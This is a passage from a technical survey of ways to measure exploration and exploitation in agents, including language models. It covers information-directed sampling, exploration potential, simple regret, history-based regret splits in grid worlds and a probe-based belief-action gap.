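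Rewarding an agent for surprising observations can lead it even further astray. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display switched off. Play mode keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. If the reward is the surprise of each observation, every optimal policy chooses play mode, however little the agent discounts later rewards, because the display keeps producing surprising observations even though the agent learns nothing from them.

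Viteri and colleagues compare policies by their histories alone. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone could use A's history to imitate the histories B would have produced, to any desired accuracy and in every possible world. By this standard, the inspecting agent explores strictly better than the playing agent, because anyone can simulate a display whose rule is known, but no one can tell from a finite period of silence whether the alarm will ever ring. Some forms of information gain also favour policies that explore worse by this standard. However, the undiscounted total information gain rewards every improvement if the number of possible worlds is finite and the prior rules none of them out. The comparison ignores external reward, so it can't show whether the agent did anything useful with its evidence.

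### Regret per bit

One response is to count only bits about which action is best, and to compare them with what they cost. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, define the information ratio as

$$\Psi_t = \frac{\Delta_t^2}{g_t}$$

where Δ_t is the expected regret in round t against the truly best action, and g_t is the expected information gain about which action that is. Their algorithm, information-directed sampling, chooses the mix of actions with the lowest ratio in each round. Trying the sealed option in the first round has an expected regret of 7 − 4 = 3 and gains 0.97 bits, so its ratio is 9/0.97, or about 9.3. Playing safe has a regret of 2 and gains no information, so its ratio is infinite.

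Russo and Van Roy illustrate the difference between useful and irrelevant information with a shop that can show a customer any selection of its products. The customer picks their favourite and leaves a review, and the shop's reward is the customer's satisfaction. Showing everything is always best, so the shop doesn't need to learn the customer's tastes. An algorithm that seeks information about all those tastes will still remove the favourite from the display to find out what comes second, then keep removing products to learn the rest of the ranking. Information-directed sampling shows everything from the start.

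A measure that looks only one step ahead can make the opposite mistake. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability one half, and another pays 1 with probability either three quarters or one quarter. If the better case has a prior probability of at most one quarter, a single win on the uncertain arm can't raise its expected payoff above one half. The knowledge gradient algorithm values an observation by how much it improves the very next decision, so it assigns zero value to trying the uncertain arm and never does. With a prior of exactly one quarter, however, two wins in a row would raise the expected payoff to 0.625, so two tries together have value even though a single try has none. The information ratio takes this into account because each try still reduces the uncertainty about which arm is best.

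The ratio also leads to a limit on total regret. If it never exceeds Ψ, the regret in each round is at most √(Ψg_t). The information gains can't add up to more than the initial uncertainty H about the best action, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] \le \sqrt{\Psi H T}$$

*Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) notes that a bound of this kind holds for any algorithm. Which information the denominator should measure is open to debate. *A Bit Better?* (Devraj, Van Roy and Xu, 2021) describes a version that counts information about the whole environment and investigates whether other measures would improve the algorithm's results.

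The ratio is an inadequate test for unused information because it can be infinite for both agents. The never-try agent loses reward without learning anything. After seeing a 10, the one-try agent also loses reward without learning anything, because it has nothing left to learn. An evaluator can distinguish them only by checking how much uncertainty about the best action remained.

Bits about the best action do have a general connection to reward. Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, show that if an agent with K arms gathers at most R bits about the best one over T rounds, its worst-case regret is at least of order

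$$\sqrt{\frac{T K \log K}{R}}$$

Halving the bits therefore raises this minimum worst-case regret by about 41%. For Thompson sampling, regret also has a proven upper limit that falls as the bits increase. But that limit applies to an algorithm that acts on what it learns, so it doesn't guarantee low regret for an agent that gathers plenty of bits and ignores them.

### Exploration potential

Leike's exploration potential measures remaining ignorance in units of reward instead of bits. For each environment that is still possible, it takes the policy that would be best there and asks how far the agent's current estimate of that policy's value is from its value in that environment. It then averages these errors using the posterior probabilities:

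$$\text{EP}(h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\left|V_\nu^{\pi^*_\nu}(h) - \hat{V}^{\pi^*_\nu}(h)\right|$$

Here ν is a possible environment, w(ν | h) is its posterior probability, π\*_ν is its best policy, and V̂ is the agent's estimate. A high exploration potential means the agent still has much to explore.

Before the first try, the agent's estimate for the sealed option is 4. If the sealed option pays 10, it is the best choice and the agent's estimate for it is 6 too low. If it pays 0, the safe option is the best choice and the agent's estimate of 5 for that option is correct. The exploration potential per round is therefore 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, and it falls to zero after one try. If the safe option paid 11, the exploration potential would be zero from the start, like the value of a look.

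Leike proves that, under certain conditions, an agent can learn to act optimally in the long run only if its exploration potential goes to zero. A low exploration potential is also enough for this, provided the agent gradually stops exploring and switches to the policy it estimates to be best. An agent that never makes this switch can have an exploration potential of zero and still receive little reward.

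In Leike's simulations with four arms, a strategy that always pulled the best arm had no regret, but its exploration potential hardly fell because it learned nothing about the other arms. Leike also considered replacing the estimate with the value of the policy the agent will actually follow. That version would detect a failure to use information, but it requires someone to predict the agent's future behaviour. If the agent uses the measure to choose its actions, the definition becomes circular.

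### Information gain as a guide to action

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* analyzes an agent that picks the action with the highest sum of reward and information gain. To keep the agent from abandoning a good action too early, the information gain must be at least as large as the error the agent may be making in underestimating that action. After N tries, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the information gain shrinks in proportion to 1/N. After 100 tries, the error has fallen to a tenth of its original size and the information gain to a hundredth. If early results make the best action look bad, the information gain is soon too small to make the agent try it again, and the agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

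Taking the square root of the information gain corrects the mismatch. Total regret then grows roughly with the square root of time, but the guarantee is still no better than that of Bayes-UCBVI, an established algorithm that bases its bonus on uncertainty about reward. When an adversary picks each new goal after seeing the agent's data, the regret of Bayes-UCBVI can grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes, while the corrected information-seeking agent keeps its square-root rate. The uncorrected agent uses its estimates faithfully but stops collecting data too soon, so its losses come from information it never gathered, even though its objective explicitly rewards gathering it.

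### Good questions and good shots

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) measured separately how language models gather information and how they use it in a version of the board game Battleship. One player, the Captain, has to sink ships hidden on an 8 × 8 grid with at most 40 shots and may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions. A second player, who sees the whole board, answers them. In the tests of Captains, GPT-5 answered every question so that differences in answer quality would not distort the comparison.

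Grand and colleagues scored each question by its expected information gain about the board. Because they assumed one answer in ten is wrong, a question could yield at most 0.531 bits. They scored the shots by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the Captain hits most of the ship squares and wastes few shots on water. Each version of the Captain played 54 games.

On their own, Llama-4-Scout scored 0.367, GPT-4o 0.450 and GPT-5 0.716. Grand and colleagues then had each model propose several questions and used a program to pick the most informative. This raised the information gain by up to 0.227 bits per question but had little effect on how Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o played, and their shooting scores rose by only 0.021 to 0.026.

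The small improvement doesn't prove that the models wasted the answers, because information about the board may not help with the next few shots. A further test makes that explanation less likely. Grand and colleagues had the program also choose the shots and decide when to ask and when to shoot. It tracked which boards fitted the answers and fired at the square most likely to hold a ship. Llama-4-Scout's score then rose to 0.764 and GPT-4o's to 0.782. Since better questions alone had added so little, most of the gain must depend on better shots and timing. GPT-5, a stronger model that is also more than a year old, gained little from help with questions and shots. It also asked only about eight questions per game, compared with more than 14 for the weaker models.

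The question scores also reveal failures to use information. Without help, 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's had an expected information gain of zero, which means the answer already followed from what the model had seen. A model learns nothing from such a question, but may have asked it because it failed to infer the answer from its history.

### A good final choice or a good total

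Cumulative regret adds up the losses from every round, including those in which the agent was deliberately testing options. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, study an agent that tests arms for n rounds and then recommends one. They judge it by its simple regret, which counts only the quality of the recommendation:

$$r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}$$

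where J_n is the recommended arm. Which measure is appropriate depends on who bears the cost of the tests. In a trial for a severe disease, every test is also a patient's treatment, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics company that compares face creams before a launch cares about the cream it will sell and not about how well the rejected ones moisturised.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that the lower an algorithm's guaranteed cumulative regret, the higher its minimum simple regret on some problems. To keep cumulative regret low, an algorithm has to stop testing arms that look bad, and the best algorithms pull each inferior arm only on the order of log n times. If the best arm's early rewards are low by chance, so few pulls are unlikely to reveal the mistake. Testing all arms equally often makes simple regret shrink exponentially with n, while under algorithms with logarithmic cumulative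 regret it shrinks no faster than a power of n. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) concludes that the two goals require different algorithms. However, this result concerns long trials, and for small or moderate n the algorithms with low cumulative regret can also make the better recommendation.

If an agent's task is to make a recommendation, testing all arms equally is a sensible way to gather data. The agent seems to ignore its results, since it keeps pulling arms that have done badly, but an evaluator who counted those pulls as unused information would be applying the wrong benchmark.

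### What was learned and what was done with it

The sealed option shows which of these quantities depend on what an agent learned and which depend on how it acted. The table gives expected values for the ten-round game. Each agent's recommendation is the option it would choose in an eleventh round. The late-try agent would use its discovery in that round.

| Agent | Total reward | Cumulative regret against full information | Bits gained | Exploration potential at the end | Simple regret |
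|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-try | 50 | 20 | 0 | 2.4 | 2 |
| One-try | 49 | 21 | 0.97 | 0 | 2 |
| Late-try | 49 | 21 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Bayes-optimal | 67 | 3 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |

Bits gained and exploration potential describe only what was learned, so they are the same for every agent that tried the sealed option. So does Lidayan and colleagues' value of information, because it assumes an optimal user. Cumulative regret and simple regret describe what the agent did, but not why. The one-try agent, which ignored its discovery, has the same cumulative regret as the agent that made the discovery too late and the same simple regret as the agent that never made it. Only the one-try agent combines an exploration potential of zero with a poor final choice, so an evaluator needs one measure of each kind to identify it.

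## Splitting regret with a perfect user of the agent's own history

To identify the one-try agent in the ten-round game, an evaluator needed separate measures of what the agent had learned and how it acted. In a paper at the 2025 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Grams and colleagues express both in units of reward. They compute how much a perfect planner could have earned using the agent's own history, and use this figure to split the gap between the full-information return and the agent's actual return.

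### From one gap to two

The calculation for an episode has four steps:

1. The agent plays the episode, and the evaluator adds what it observed to the history from earlier episodes.
2. The evaluator, who knows the whole environment, computes the full-information return R\*.
3. A planning program that makes no mistakes, called an oracle, receives only the agent's history and computes the best return available from it. This is the history-optimal return, R_σ.
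4. The evaluator subtracts the history-optimal return from the full-information return, and the agent's actual return R from the history-optimal return.

The two differences add up to the regret against full information:

$$\underbrace{R^{*} - R}_{\text{regret}} \;=\; \underbrace{(R^{*} - R_\sigma)}_{\text{exploration gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{(R_\sigma - R)}_{\text{exploitation gap}}$$

The equation holds for any value of R_σ, because R_σ cancels out. The split is meaningful only if R_σ is the best return that the history allows, which depends on the oracle.

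This oracle only exploits the places and rewards that the agent has already found, and doesn't try anything unknown. After the never-try agent's ten safe rounds, for example, the history-optimal return under this oracle is 50, although a planner with the right prior would try the sealed option, for an expected return of 67. The method therefore counts the never-try agent's whole regret of 20 as exploration gap, including the 3 that no learner could have avoided.

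### Regret can rise while the agent learns

Grams and colleagues illustrate the split with an agent whose regret is 6 in one episode, all of it exploration gap. In a later episode, the full-information return is 15, the history-optimal return is 12 and the agent earns 3. The exploration gap is 15 − 12 = 3 and the exploitation gap is 12 − 3 = 9, so regret has doubled to 12. The agent has halved the part of its regret that comes from missing information, but someone who looked only at the return would conclude that it had got worse.

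If the environment was the same in both episodes, the agent earned 9 in the earlier one, the most its history allowed at that point, and could have earned 9 again by repeating its moves. It earned 3 instead, so it gave up 6, although the exploitation gap is 9. The other 3 is the increase in the best known return from 9 to 12. The agent discovered that improvement only during the later episode, so it couldn't have planned to collect it from the start.

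An exploitation gap can therefore include reward that the agent had no chance to collect. An evaluator could avoid this by giving the oracle only what the agent knew when the episode began. That would change the example's split to 6 and 6, but it would also remove a property the method needs.

### Why the oracle sees the episode it scores

For both gaps to represent losses, neither can be negative. The three returns have to come in a fixed order:

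$$R^{*} \;\ge\; R_\sigma \;\ge\; R$$

The first inequality holds because a planner that knows the whole environment can choose any route that a planner with partial knowledge can. The second holds because the oracle can always repeat the agent's moves and earn the same return.

Copying is possible only if the oracle has seen the episode being scored. Suppose an agent enters an unfamiliar environment and walks straight to a reward of 9 by luck. An oracle that has seen only earlier episodes has no information about this environment. If it assumes a return of 0, the exploitation gap is 0 − 9 = −9, as if the agent had used more information than it had. If the oracle has also seen the finished episode, the history-optimal return is at least 9, so the exploitation gap can't fall below zero.

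The environment also has to be deterministic, so that the same moves from the same start always bring the same results. Suppose instead that one action gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability and another always gives 4. Someone who knows these odds can expect at most 5 from a single choice, so the full-information return is 5. If an agent takes the risky action and receives 10, its regret is −5. An oracle that treated this 10 as a fixed reward would set the history-optimal return at 10, and the exploration gap would also be −5. A random environment therefore requires a different construction based on expected returns, and usually an approximate oracle. The rewards must also return to the same places at the start of each episode, or the agent's map will be out of date.

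### Treasure Rooms and mazes

Grams and colleagues tested the method on language models in grid environments adapted from reinforcement learning. In the Dark Treasure Rooms, the grid contains objects with different rewards. The agent doesn't know where they are at the start and learns this by moving around over several episodes. The grids measured 4 × 4, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 cells. The second environment was a set of mazes, which have a more complicated layout and fewer rewards.

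Grids suit the method because the agent's history is a partial map. A route-finding program can search this map for the route that collects the most reward, which gives the history-optimal return. The same search on the complete map gives the full-information return. Both calculations are exact and don't depend on whether the agent remembered the map or could plan a route.

The researchers tested eleven models, all but one of them from 2024, ranging from small open models such as Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. These models are now several generations old. The baseline was a random walk. In the main prompt, the researchers told the models to explore in order to gather information that would raise later returns.

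The table gives results for the last episode, averaged over the three sizes of Treasure Room. The gaps are fractions of the highest possible reward, which makes rooms with different rewards comparable. Coverage is the share of the grid that the agent explored. The last column is the average actual return divided by the average history-optimal return.

| Agent | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Coverage | Share of history-optimal return earned |
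|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.32 | 0.53 | 69% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.14 | 54% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.09 | 58% | 87% |
| Mistral Large | 0.07 | 0.26 | 79% | 72% |
| o1-mini | 0.06 | 0.38 | 88% | 61% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini have similar total return gaps (0.38 and 0.43), but for different reasons. Most of Claude's gap arose because it never found the better objects. o1-mini found nearly everything but lost reward because it didn't take the best route through what it had found.

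In the 5 × 5 rooms, Grams and colleagues found no significant differences in return between Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 and o1-mini, although their exploration gaps differed significantly. A model can also earn a higher return than another despite gathering less useful information. Across all the rooms, Gemma 2 (9B) earned an average of 5.18 and the small version of Llama 3.1 earned 3.27, but a perfect planner could have earned only 8.53 with Gemma's history, compared with 10.56 with the Llama model's.

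### Exploring less than a random walk

Only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro had significantly smaller exploration gaps in the last episode than the random walk. All five models with fewer than 30 billion weights had larger average gaps than the random walk, between 0.38 and 0.60, and covered at most half of the grid. Huang and colleagues had earlier claimed that weak models can do the exploring for stronger ones. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues used household environments, which contain few rooms and are easy to cover.

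The models tended to return to places where they had found high rewards early on, and to neglect the rest. Most also covered significantly less of the grid as it grew. Claude's coverage stayed consistent but averaged only 58%. All the models had their largest exploration gaps in the mazes.

An agent that plays several episodes on a small grid can't avoid revisiting cells, especially near its starting point, so a high revisit rate doesn't necessarily mean that it explored badly. Revisits made up 86% to 95% of the models' exploration and 89% of the random walk's. The exploration gap is more informative, since it measures how much reward the agent misses because of what it hasn't learned.

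An agent can also cover more of the environment and still have a larger exploration gap. The random walk covered 69% of the rooms and Claude covered 58%, but Claude had a slightly smaller gap because what it found was more useful to a planner. An unexplored cell matters only if a better route would pass through it. Higher coverage still tends to come with a smaller gap in these rooms, since the designers placed the rewards at random. Grams and colleagues acknowledge the random placement as a limitation, because it prevents a model from using knowledge about the world to work out where to look. In an ordinary kitchen, by contrast, an agent looking for milk could start with the fridge.

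### The same fraction used, a larger gap

The exploitation gap depends on how much the agent has learned as well as how well it uses that information. An agent that has found nothing has a history-optimal return of zero, so its exploitation gap is also zero. This makes the gap hard to compare between agents with different histories. Gemma 2 (9B) and o1-mini both earned about 61% of what their histories allowed, but Gemma's exploitation gap is 0.15 and o1-mini's is 0.38. The gap for o1-mini is larger because its history-optimal return was more than twice Gemma's, 19.40 compared with 8.53.

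The random walk is a useful check because it ignores its history by design. Its exploration gap averaged 0.49 over all episodes and had fallen to 0.32 by the last one, while its exploitation gap averaged 0.37 and had risen to 0.53. Its total gap hardly changed, at 0.86 on average and 0.85 in the last episode. The random walk kept finding new rewards by accident, but what it found never affected its next move, and the rising exploitation gap correctly reflects this growing stock of unused information.

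#### What the percentages mean

The published table also gives the percentage of the total gap due to each part. These percentages differ from the ratios of the average gaps beside them. For Claude in the last episode, gaps of 0.09 and 0.29 would make exploitation about 24% of the total, but the table gives 29%. For o1-mini, gaps of 0.38 and 0.06 would make it about 86%, but the table gives 79%.

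The difference is too large to come from rounding. The researchers probably calculated the percentages for each run and then averaged them, which gives a run that lost little reward as much weight as one that lost a lot. Suppose one run loses 0.8, all through exploitation, and another loses 0.1, all through exploration. Averaging exploitation's shares of 100% and 0% gives 50%, although exploitation caused 0.8 of the 0.9 lost, or 89%. Dividing the average gaps instead shows where most of the reward was lost.

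### A language model in the oracle's place

Grams and colleagues also tried replacing the exact planner with Llama 3.3 70B as the exploiter. If this had worked, evaluators could have used the method on tasks for which no one can write a route-finding program. They concluded that they could not measure the history-optimal return reliably this way.

The algebra shows why a weak exploiter is a problem. If it falls short of the true history-optimal return by an amount e, the two measured gaps become

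$$(R^{*} - R_\sigma) + e \qquad\text{and}\qquad (R_\sigma - R) - e$$

The exploiter's errors make the agent appear to have explored less and used its information better than it did. In the earlier example with returns of 15, 12 and 3, an exploiter that reaches only 8 would change the gaps from 3 and 9 to 7 and 5. Most of the loss would then seem to come from poor exploration. If the agent earned more than 8, the exploitation gap would be negative.

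The gaps still add up to the regret, so checking their sum wouldn't reveal the mistake. The error may also differ between agents, since a long and complicated history is probably harder for a language model to exploit than a short one. Comparing how well two agents explore would then partly measure how easy their histories are to exploit.

### A gap that follows the instructions

The researchers had told the models to gather information, and an agent that follows this instruction will often skip a known reward to explore elsewhere. The method counts the skipped reward as exploitation gap, so the first table doesn't establish that o1-mini was bad at using information. Grams and colleagues describe the larger models as sacrificing reward to explore.

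They also tested two other instructions, one calling for strict exploitation and one telling the models to disregard the task and explore any places they had not visited. Each entry in the next table shows the average history-optimal return followed by the average actual return on 7 × 7 grids, where the full-information return was about 20. The figures for the main prompt are back-calculated from the published percentage changes.

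| Model | Strict exploitation | Exploration for the task (main prompt) | Exploration only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.2 / 10.2 | 13.9 / 12.3 | 20.0 / 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.7 / 6.9 | 14.5 / 12.2 | 18.5 / 1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.6 / 5.4 | 14.4 / 8.5 | 18.7 / 0.7 |
| Mistral Large | 12.9 / 11.6 | 18.3 / 13.0 | 19.5 / 3.5 |
| o1-mini | 18.0 / 9.6 | 18.8 / 11.2 | 18.5 / 6.9 |

When the prompt asked only for exploration, Claude found everything a perfect planner needed, so its exploration gap in the last episode was zero, but its exploitation gap was 0.70. When the prompt asked for strict exploitation, the same model's exploitation gap was zero. Its ability hadn't changed, so most of the 0.70 must be reward it gave up because the prompt asked it to explore.

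The exploitation gap can be misleading on its own. With the exploration-only prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro's exploitation gap in the last episode was 0.91, compared with 0.55 for the random walk on the same grids, so by this measure Gemini seems to disregard its history more than an agent that can't use its history at all. But Gemini had reduced its exploration gap to 0.05, while the random walk's was 0.34. It was probably using its history to avoid places it already knew, which is a good use of information if the aim is to explore.

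The results for o1-mini are harder to explain. Its exploitation gap was about 11% larger under the strict exploitation prompt than under the main prompt. It still covered 63% of the grid, far more than Claude's 24%, and earned just over half of what its history allowed. It may have failed to turn its map into a good route, or it may have kept exploring despite the instruction, and the gap fits both explanations. There is more reason to suspect unused information in o1-mini than in the other four models, because the instruction to explore can't account for its loss.

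Claude's zero is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks. With the exploitation prompt, it explored so little that its history-optimal return was only about half of the full-information return. It may have needed only to repeat a short route to a reward it had found early. All five models in the table earned less with this prompt than with the main one. Four of them gathered less information but used it better, so their exploitation gaps were smaller.

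#### One instruction, different behaviour

Models also differ in how they interpret an instruction to explore. With the main prompt, Mistral Small behaved much as it did when the prompt asked for exploitation, while Mistral Large behaved more as it did when the prompt asked only for exploration. Differences between their exploitation gaps therefore partly reflect how they interpreted the prompt. Grams and colleagues see a practical use in this, since a developer can try several prompts in a simulated environment and see how each one changes the two gaps.

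The weakest models still had an exploration gap when told to explore everything (0.57 for Mistral 7B and 0.26 for Gemma 2 9B), which suggests that they lacked the ability as well as the inclination to search. For o1-mini, the gap was slightly larger with this instruction than with the main prompt, so it apparently searched at least as well when aiming for future reward as when aiming for new places.

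### When a sacrifice is worth making

Whether giving up reward makes sense depends on how often the agent can use what it finds. Let c be the reward that exploring loses in this episode compared with the best route already known. Let g be the amount by which the agent expects its discoveries to raise the best known return, and k the number of later episodes in the same environment. If the agent will use what it finds and has no other chance to explore, the sacrifice is worth making when

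$$k\,g > c$$

In the example where regret doubled, the agent gave up 6 and raised its best known return by 3. If it uses the discovery, it breaks even after two more episodes and gains from the third onwards. If there are no more episodes, it has lost 6 without any benefit. The method gives the same exploitation gap of 9 in either case, because that gap doesn't depend on k.

An exploitation gap can therefore be read as a failure to use information only when nothing remains worth exploring. An evaluator can come close to this condition by telling the agent that an episode is the last and asking for as much reward as possible. Both parts matter, because an agent that doesn't know the episode is the last may reasonably give up reward to learn something useful for later ones, and so may an agent told only to gather information for the future.

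Having the agents play the ten-round game twice with the same sealed option shows the effect of an announced ending. Before the second game, the evaluator announces that it is the last. The never-try and one-try agents choose the safe option throughout the second game, while the late-try and Bayes-optimal agents use what they learned in the first game. The table gives the average exploration gap followed by the average exploitation gap.

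| Agent | First game | Announced last game |
|---|---|---|
| Never-try | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| One-try | 0 / 21 | 0 / 20 |
| Late-try | 0 / 21 | 0 / 0 |
| Bayes-optimal | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 |

In the first game, the method can't distinguish the one-try agent, which learned the sealed option's payoff and then ignored it for nine rounds, from the late-try agent, which learned the payoff only in the last round. The oracle sees the complete history in both cases and plans as if the payoff had been known from the start. Even the Bayes-optimal agent has an average exploitation gap of 3, a loss that no learner can avoid. The second game removes these false alarms, and only the one-try agent still has an exploitation gap.

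Announcing the end doesn't remove every reason to explore, since a discovery early in the last episode can still help later in it. If the never-try agent tried the sealed option in the first round of the last game, it would be making the best choice, but its average exploitation gap would rise from 0 to 3. To rule this out, the evaluator has to choose a case in which the history already contains everything worth knowing, or an episode too short for new discoveries to be useful. If the exploration gap is zero before the last episode begins, further exploration can't help. The agent may not know this, but the evaluator can tell it that it has already found everything useful.

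For the grid experiments, an evaluator could run a test of this kind by giving the model a rich history, such as the one Claude gathered when it explored everything, then announcing a final episode and asking the model to collect as much reward as possible. Unlike the prompt for strict exploitation, this would fix how much the model knows before testing whether it can use that knowledge. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) separates the two abilities more completely by giving models exploration and exploitation as different tasks.

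An exploitation gap that remains under these conditions is good evidence that the agent didn't make full use of its history to earn reward, but it doesn't show whether the agent forgot part of that history, disbelieved it, planned badly or held back on purpose.

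## Splitting one decision into missing knowledge and unused belief

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues try to distinguish an agent that disbelieves what it has seen from one that believes it but does not act on it. They estimate what the agent believes when it makes a single decision, then compare its action with the best action given that belief.

### Deriving the split

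Let q(s) be the probability the agent assigns to state s, and Q(s, a) the value of taking action a in that state. The expected local regret compares the agent's action with the choices of someone who always knows the state, averaged over the agent's belief:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s,a')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

Adding and subtracting the expected value of the best single action under the agent's belief splits the regret in two:

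$$\Delta = \underbrace{\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{q}[Q(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[Q(s,a)]}_{\text{belief-action gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s,a')\right] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{q}[Q(s,a')]}_{\text{value of perfect information}}$$

The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best single action minus that of the action taken, both calculated under the agent's estimated belief. The rest of the expected regret is the expected value of perfect information about the state, which doesn't depend on the action the agent takes.

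Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.7 to state 1 and 0.3 to state 2. Action A yields 10 in state 1, action B yields 10 in state 2, and each yields 0 in the other state. Someone who knew the state would always get 10. Under the agent's belief, A has an expected value of 7 and B has an expected value of 3. If the agent chooses B, its expected local regret is 10 − 3 = 7, which is the sum of a belief-action gap of 7 − 3 = 4 and a value of perfect information of 10 − 7 = 3. If it chooses A, the gap is zero and the regret is 3.

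The next table applies the split to the safe and sealed options, counting only the next payoff.

| Agent | Probability it gives to a 10 | Expected local regret | Belief-action gap | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a 10, believes it, plays safe | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Saw a 10, puts it down to luck, plays safe | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Never tried the sealed option, plays safe | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
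| Never tried the sealed option, tries it now | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Only the agent that believes the sealed option pays 10 and still avoids it has a large belief-action gap. The agent that dismissed the evidence has the same figures as the agent that never had any. To tell these two apart, an evaluator also needs the history-based split, in which the agent that dismissed the evidence has an exploitation gap.

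If several rounds remain, trying the sealed option is the best choice, so the gap of 1 for the agent that tries it is a false alarm. The calculation leaves out what the agent will learn, so the measure is fair to an agent that explores only if the values include later rewards.

The measure also does not detect false beliefs. In the two-state example, an agent in state 1 that is certain it is in state 2 will choose B and receive 0 instead of 10, but its expected local regret is zero.

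### Estimating the belief and the values

Okcu and colleagues tested the split on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in a 9 × 9 grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid, its own position and whether it had the key, but no record of earlier steps. It wrote out its reasoning and then chose one of four directions. The data cover 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. For comparison, the researchers also forced the model to choose a direction before any reasoning.

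They estimated the model's beliefs with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while it processes text). Separate probes predicted the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, using the activations at the last three tokens (word fragments) of either the prompt or the reasoning. The researchers then multiplied the three sets of probabilities, set impossible combinations to zero and rescaled the rest to get a belief over the 142 possible states of the grid.

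The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the states and tested them on the rest. The probes were always right about the key and the door before the agent reasoned, and right in about 89% of cases afterward. Their accuracy on the agent's exact cell fell from 34.8% to 13.1%, compared with 2.6% for random guessing, and the share of predictions within one step of that cell fell from 95.5% to 60.8%.

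For the values, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's choices to the values that would explain them. Every move in the grid has a certain result, so they set the value of a move equal to the value g of the state it leads to, written T(s, a). They assumed that the agent chooses higher-valued moves more often, according to

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\,g(T(s,a))}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\,g(T(s,a'))}}$$

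and adjusted g until this formula made the agent's actual choices as likely as possible. If one move leads to a state valued 1 higher than another, the formula predicts that the agent will choose it about 2.7 times as often. The resulting belief-action gaps therefore describe tendencies to choose and can't be converted into reward.

### Results before and after reasoning

The researchers fitted the probes and the values separately for the choices before and after reasoning. The table gives averages for all decisions, for the 2,465 decisions in which every probe was right both times, and for the 762 decisions in states that were not in the probes' training data. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities in the estimated belief are.

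| Quantity (before → after reasoning) | All decisions | All probes right | Unseen states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected local regret | 0.681 → 0.582 | 0.676 → 0.554 | 0.700 → 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.514 → 0.288 | 0.316 → 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 → 0.314 | 0.163 → 0.266 | 0.384 → 0.472 |
| Entropy | 1.494 → 2.085 | 1.106 → 1.811 | 2.788 → 3.020 |

In every group, the belief-action gap fell and the value of perfect information rose. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring a model's actions closer to the best choice given its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

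The unseen states are the fairest test because a probe can be overconfident about states from its training data. For these states, the gap fell by 0.117 but the value of perfect information rose by 0.088, so total regret fell by only 0.029. The increase in missing knowledge offset about three quarters of the apparent improvement in using beliefs.

### Other reasons for a smaller gap

The label "missing knowledge" doesn't fit this experiment. The prompt shows the whole grid, so the model has nothing to gather and its exploration gap is zero in every decision. The value of perfect information can therefore only reflect what the probes failed to recover from the activations. They may recover less after reasoning because the model no longer needs its position by then. When the researchers cut the reasoning off at many points and forced a choice, the preferred move typically stopped changing about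 halfway through. The limitations they discuss include the grid being simple and deterministic, but not that full visibility changes what this term measures.

A vaguer belief can also shrink the gap without any change in behaviour. Suppose the agent in the two-state example always chooses B, and let p be the probability it gives to state 1. As long as p is at least one half, its belief-action gap is

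$$10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1)$$

which is 8 when p is 0.9, 4 when p is 0.7 and zero when p is 0.5, because both actions then look equally good. The estimated beliefs in the experiment did become vaguer. Okcu and colleagues report this openly, but they don't work out how much of the smaller gap it explains. Their check on decisions in which every probe was right doesn't settle the matter, since a probe can rank the right answer first and still spread its probability more widely. In that group, entropy rose by 0.705, more than in the others.

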